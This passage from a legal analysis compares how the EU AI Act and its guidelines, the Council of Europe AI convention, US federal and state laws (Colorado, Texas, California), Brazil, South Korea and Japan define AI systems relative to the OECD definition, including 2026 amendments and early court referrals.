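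A better argument for exempting old software is that regulators already know how it behaves, but this concerns risk, which a transitional rule can address. The European Commission mentions in a footnote that the Act already has such a rule for systems on the market before a cut-off date.

The test for simple prediction excludes systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even when they technically use machine learning. Read literally, it would exclude a large neural network that forecast no better than last week's average. Yet a poor model that affects people's loans or medical care needs more supervision than a good one. The examples point to a narrower rule that excludes only programs that actually calculate an average, and a court would have good reason to prefer it.

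The European Commission's guidelines seem to contradict the OECD on how autonomous different outputs are. The Commission says that predictions require the least human involvement, whereas the OECD's explanatory memorandum ranks predictions as the least autonomous output and decisions as the most. The OECD considers what happens after the output appears, because someone still has to act on a prediction, while a decision takes effect directly. The Commission may have meant that a program can produce a prediction without human help, but this is equally true of the other outputs. A few paragraphs later, the Commission describes a decision as a fully automated process "without any human intervention", which supports the OECD's order.

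An output's category also depends on how people use it. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* cites SCHUFA, a data-protection case about a German credit agency that calculated probabilities and left the lending decision to banks. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that calculating the probability was itself automated decision-making if the bank drew strongly on it. Any kind of output is enough for Article 3(1), so the category doesn't affect what the Article covers, but it does matter for deciding how much human oversight a system needs.

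### Reactions to the guidelines

The law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* calls the guidelines helpful but says they lack a practical way for organisations to assess their own software with legal certainty. According to Sun and colleagues, Tomić and Štimac (2025) make a similar complaint about the Act itself, arguing that Article 3(1) describes AI as a concept and gives regulators too little to check. They propose an additional definition based on features that any AI system should have: decision models, data and an interface. This would be easier to apply, but a spreadsheet also has data and an interface, so whether it qualified would depend on what counts as a decision model.

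According to Sun and colleagues, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues (2025) stress that both lawyers and AI experts need to understand the definitions. The guidelines' passage on regression does not meet this need, because a statistician would not describe regression as an optimisation method. The organisation Algorithm Audit published its own guidance on the definition in 2025, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of demand for clarity.

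Villalobos-Quesada is more concerned about excessive caution. A Dutch non-governmental organisation has advised organisations to "err on the side of caution", and Villalobos-Quesada reports the same tendency in their own research group. Treating simple statistical tools as AI takes time and money, and national authorities may disagree about which tools count as AI.

The main defence of the guidelines is that nobody could have drawn a sharp line that would last. The law firm CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act* notes that flexibility and legal certainty "pull in different directions". The Commission rejects mechanical application of the definition and, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on 'AI' definition under act* (2025) reports, intends the guidelines to "evolve over time". This justifies vague thresholds but not examples that contradict each other, which the Commission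 could correct without making the definition less flexible.

The European Commission adds that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements under the Act, since most duties apply to prohibited, high-risk or certain other uses. This makes a broad definition less burdensome, but the claim is slightly too strong. Article 4 gives providers and deployers of any AI system, even a low-risk spam filter, a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI.

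### The 2026 amendments and the first court cases

In July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. It softened Article 4, which now requires firms to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. It also narrowed the term "safety component", which helps to decide which AI systems in regulated products are high-risk. Software used solely for convenience or efficiency generally no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The legislators thus reduced the Act's burden by changing the categories that build on the definition, much as the OECD had advised.

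The amendments also postponed the duties for which the definition's boundary matters most. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the duties for listed high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Two new bans, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026. These bans raise little doubt about what counts as an AI system, because image generators easily meet the definition in Article 3(1).

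In November 2024, the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria referred the first questions about the Act to the Court of Justice. A telecoms company had sued a customer over unpaid bills, and Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains that the customer objected to the automatic calculation of the fees. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, mostly about consumer law and Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI. The Sofia court did not ask whether the billing program is an AI system. If the program only applies the company's tariff to a customer's usage, it is close to a standard example of the software that recital 12 excludes.

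The same court sent a second request in the dispute, which the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected as manifestly inadmissible in December 2025 because it lacked sufficient information (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) argued in May that neither C-806/24 nor another Bulgarian case, C-245/25, could yet succeed under Article 86, which was not due to apply until August.

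C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers that was still pending in August 2026, comes closer to the definition. A court expert used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian judges ask whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The "or" means that automation alone could qualify, but under recital 12 it is not enough. Because only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system, the Court could rule on Article 3(1) even though no question cites it. If the software only applies fixed equations of motion, recital 12 suggests that it falls outside the Act.

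## The Council of Europe convention and national laws

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has written the OECD's 2023 definition into a treaty. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, on 17 May 2024, and states could sign it from 5 September. Article 2 repeats both sentences of the OECD's definition almost word for word (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council wrote that outputs "may influence" physical or virtual environments, where the OECD wrote "can influence". This should not change which systems are covered, because neither word requires the influence to occur. Autonomy and adaptiveness stay in the second sentence, where they exclude no systems, so the convention, unlike the EU AI Act, does not require a system to have some autonomy.

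### The drafters' explanatory report

The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives the drafters' reasons for using the OECD's text. They thought highly of the OECD experts' work, and they wanted countries to share terminology so that a state with obligations under several AI instruments could apply them coherently in its own law.

The convention's explanatory report contrasts AI systems with "simpler traditional software systems" that automatically execute rules written only by people. The wording is nearly the same as in recital 12 of the EU's AI Act, but it carries less legal weight. The recital is part of the Act, while the report is separate from the convention and states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

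The contrast is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paragraph, which refers readers to the OECD's explanatory memorandum for more detail. Under the memorandum, an AI system's model can be written by hand. A government could therefore cite the same paragraph to treat a hand-built expert system either as ordinary software or as AI.

The drafters wrote the definition for the convention only and did not intend it as a universal definition of the term. States may specify it further in national law "without limiting its scope". A state could publish a list of examples or regulate additional software, but it could not exclude software that Article 2 covers and still meet its duties under the convention. A state also cannot ratify with a narrower definition of its own, because the convention permits only one reservation, which concerns the division of powers in federal states.

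A broad definition adds few obligations for the parties, because other provisions limit the convention's scope. The convention applies to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to the protection of national security. For example, a program that plans parcel routes through a warehouse could meet the definition in Article 2 and still raise no issue under the convention.

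### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

As of December 2026, the convention is not in force. In late October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Albania was the latest to sign, in June. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the convention before it can take effect. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot do so before 2027.

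The EU's ratification raises the question of what "without limiting its scope" means in practice. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act, but the Act's definition is narrower than Article 2 because it requires autonomy. It may also be narrower because the European Commission, in its guidelines, excludes some software that it accepts can infer, whereas Article 2 requires only that a system infers. It is unclear whether the guidelines exclude credit scores based on logistic regression. If they do, a lender's scoring program could be an AI system under the convention but not under the Act.

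This gap is probably harmless, because the EU's declaration says that other EU law may also help to implement the convention, and the convention allows rules that apply whatever the technology. EU data-protection law already covers some credit scoring, as the SCHUFA judgment showed. The gap would matter if software affected people's rights and no other EU law covered it.

### American texts that follow the 2019 definition

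The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research on AI, defines "artificial intelligence" rather than "AI system". Its definition in the U.S. Code (2024) still contains the OECD's 2019 phrase "human-defined objectives". Congress replaced the OECD's sentence on autonomy with AIGO's three steps. In Saint Louis University's copy of the statute, the second step is to abstract perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner".

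On a strict reading, that step excludes medical expert systems whose rules doctors wrote, one of the oldest kinds of AI, because no automated analysis produced their models. The phrase "human-defined objectives" could also raise the same dispute about language models, the newest kind, that led the OECD to delete it. These problems do little harm in an act about research, but presidents have since used the definition for other purposes. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and Donald Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 both refer to it.

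Federal law also has an older definition, which Congress passed in 2018 and which is not based on the OECD's. Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* page reproduces the text. The definition lists alternatives, and a system needs to match only one. The list includes systems that solve tasks "requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action". The medical expert system easily matches that description, so it is AI under the 2018 act but arguably not under the 2020 act.

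The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the OECD's 2019 definition for its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST kept the sentence on autonomy but dropped "human-defined" from "a given set of human-defined objectives", ten months before the OECD did. It also turned the closed list of outputs into examples. A language model fits this version whether or not humans defined its objectives, but so does much ordinary software, because the definition does not require inference.

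### Colorado, Texas, California and Brazil

Colorado's AI law was one of the first broad AI statutes in the United States. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used the first sentence of the OECD's 2023 definition, with small wording changes, and omitted the second sentence, which does not affect what the definition covers. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law* compares the definition to those of the OECD, the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110. The comparison with the order is approximate, because the order used the OECD's 2019 wording.

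Most of Colorado's duties applied only to "high-risk" AI systems, which were those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, insurance or loans. The law then listed technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spreadsheets. But this exception did not apply to a technology that met the test for high risk, so the list excluded nothing that the test did not already exclude. The list suggests that legislators thought the definition of an AI system might be wide enough to include a calculator.

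The definition omitted adaptiveness, but the rules on modifying a system addressed it. A significant deliberate change to a system could trigger a new impact assessment. Changes from the system's continued learning were exempt if the deployer had planned for them in its first assessment and documented them. This fits the OECD's view that adaptiveness matters mainly once software has qualified as AI.

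Texas used Colorado's definition word for word in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, but attached quite different duties to it. Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. The Texas act prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove intent. If a landlord's screening program unintentionally rejected a disproportionate number of disabled applicants, it would be an AI system under both laws, but only Colorado's would have required the landlord to guard against that result.

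California's Assembly Bill 2885, in force since January 2025, put a single definition of "artificial intelligence" into several existing state laws. It combines the OECD's 2023 wording on objectives and inference with NIST's phrase "engineered or machine-based system". The OECD's definition excludes a paper scorecard because it covers only "machine-based" systems. The "or" in California's version slightly weakens that limit, although a paper scorecard would hardly meet the requirement to "infer".

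The bill also describes AI as a system "that varies in its level of autonomy". Taken literally, this means a single system whose autonomy changes. The OECD reworded its own definition to prevent this misreading. A court would be unlikely to exempt a chatbot just because its autonomy is constant. The bill does not list types of output, so it covers any output that can influence an environment.

In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved an AI bill whose definition also follows the 2023 text. The definition refers to explicit or implicit objectives and to inference, moves the mention of differing degrees of autonomy into the main sentence, and drops adaptiveness. The bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, so a system that meets the definition may still be subject to few duties.

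### Colorado abandons the definition

Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, a federal lawsuit challenged it, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive".

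The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI systems. The term means technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that helps someone make a decision about an individual. The law's main duties, which begin on 1 January 2027, apply when the technology materially influences a consequential decision. An output does so only if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. The 2024 law required only that the output assist the decision and be "capable of altering" it.

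The new definition mentions neither objectives nor inference, which settles some cases that are hard to decide under EU law. A lender's logistic regression program qualifies because it processes personal data and computes a score, whether or not regression goes beyond "basic data processing". A program with weights that an analyst chose by hand also qualifies.

The law makes an odd exception for spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. A lender could avoid the law by putting the analyst's weights into such a spreadsheet, but the law would cover the same formula in a separate program. A general-purpose chatbot is the clearest example of an AI system under the OECD's definition, yet the law does not cover it as long as nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them.

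The replacement is weak evidence against the OECD's wording. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces it to concerns about overregulation, and the legislature also removed duties unrelated to the definition, such as impact assessments. But the replacement does show that a legislature can regulate automated lending and hiring decisions without first defining AI.

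### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, defines "artificial intelligence" as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities, such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. It then defines an "AI system" as an AI-based system that infers outputs for given objectives, with varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. The second definition is close to the OECD's, but software must also meet the first.

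That first test raises a question the OECD's experts avoided by defining a system rather than intelligence. A route planner that uses dynamic programming is an AI system under the OECD definition. In South Korea, its status would depend on whether finding the shortest route counts as human reasoning or merely as arithmetic. The test could make the Korean definition narrower than the OECD's, or it could make little difference if regulators interpret "reasoning" broadly.

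Japan's AI law of May 2025 departs further from the OECD definition. It defines "AI-related technology" as technology that artificially reproduces human abilities such as cognition, inference and judgement, together with information-processing systems that use it. The definition does not mention objectives, autonomy or influence on an environment. This vagueness is tolerable because the law mainly promotes research and use, and imposes no fines. Japan wrote its own definition even though its plans for AI rules were among the OECD's reasons for revising the OECD definition in 2023. If Japan ratifies the convention it signed in February 2025, it will also have to apply the definition in Article 2.

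| Text | Term defined | Objectives | Inference | Autonomy and adaptiveness | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | AI system | "explicit or implicit" | "infers, from the input it receives" | both, in a separate sentence | not in force |
| US act of 2020 | artificial intelligence | "human-defined" | "model inference", the last of three steps | neither | in force |
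| NIST framework | AI system | "a given set of objectives" | absent | autonomy only | voluntary guidance |
| Colorado, 2024 | AI system | "any explicit or implicit objective" | "infers from the inputs the system receives" | neither | replaced before taking effect |
| Texas, 2025 | AI system | same as Colorado, 2024 | same as Colorado, 2024 | neither | in force |
| California, AB 2885 | artificial intelligence | "explicit or implicit" | infers from input | autonomy only, in the main sentence | in force |
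| Brazil, Senate text | AI system | explicit or implicit | infers from data or information | autonomy only, in the main sentence | passed the Senate in December 2024 |
| South Korea | AI, then AI system | given objectives | infers outputs | both, in the main sentence | in force |
| Japan | AI-related technology | absent | only as a human ability | neither | in force |
| Colorado, 2026 | automated decision-making technology | absent | absent; "uses computation" | neither | duties start on 1 January 2027 |

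### Does a shared definition make laws work together?

The Council of Europe's drafters expected a shared definition to help, and in clear cases it does. A company that sells a chatbot in Texas, California and South Korea can assume that the laws in all three places treat the chatbot as AI, and can keep a single inventory of its AI systems. Regulators can compare rules and incidents more easily when they count roughly the same things as AI.

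Laws that copy the OECD definition match it less closely over time, because their text does not change when the OECD revises the original. The federal act of 2020 still has "human-defined objectives" three years after the OECD deleted the phrase. The convention will be harder to update than a statute, because an amendment takes effect only once every party has accepted it. A single state could therefore keep the 2023 wording in place after the OECD had revised it again. The parties' regular conference can make recommendations on how to interpret the convention, which is a more realistic way to keep up with OECD revisions.

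Colorado's 2024 law drew on two versions of the OECD definition. It used the 2023 wording to define an AI system, but it directed deployers of high-risk systems to risk-management standards that included NIST's framework, whose definition was adapted from the 2019 version. A credit-scoring program is classified the same way under both, but the result could differ for a simple rule-based tool, which NIST's wording covers whether or not it makes inferences.

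Identical words can also be read differently, because each text comes with its own guidance. In the EU, recital 12 and long Commission guidelines explain "infers", while the convention comes with only a few sentences of non-authoritative explanation. The Texas act does not define the word, so a Texas court could decide that a minimax chess program infers, although the European Commission says such a program is outside the EU AI Act.

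The largest differences are in the duties. The Texas and Colorado laws use the same definition but produce opposite results for the landlord's program. Under the convention, Norway has declared that it will apply the principles directly to private companies, whereas Ukraine has chosen to take "other appropriate measures". A company could therefore have different obligations in the two countries even if both ratified the convention and left Article 2 unchanged.

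Provisions that let companies reuse work done to comply with another law do more for compatibility than a shared definition does. Colorado's 2024 law allowed a deployer to reuse an impact assessment from another jurisdiction if it was "reasonably similar in scope and effect". A shared definition would have made it easier to show that both assessments covered the same system, but the test was whether the assessments were similar. Under a similar provision in the 2026 law, lenders can use the notice they already send under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which does not define AI, if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.
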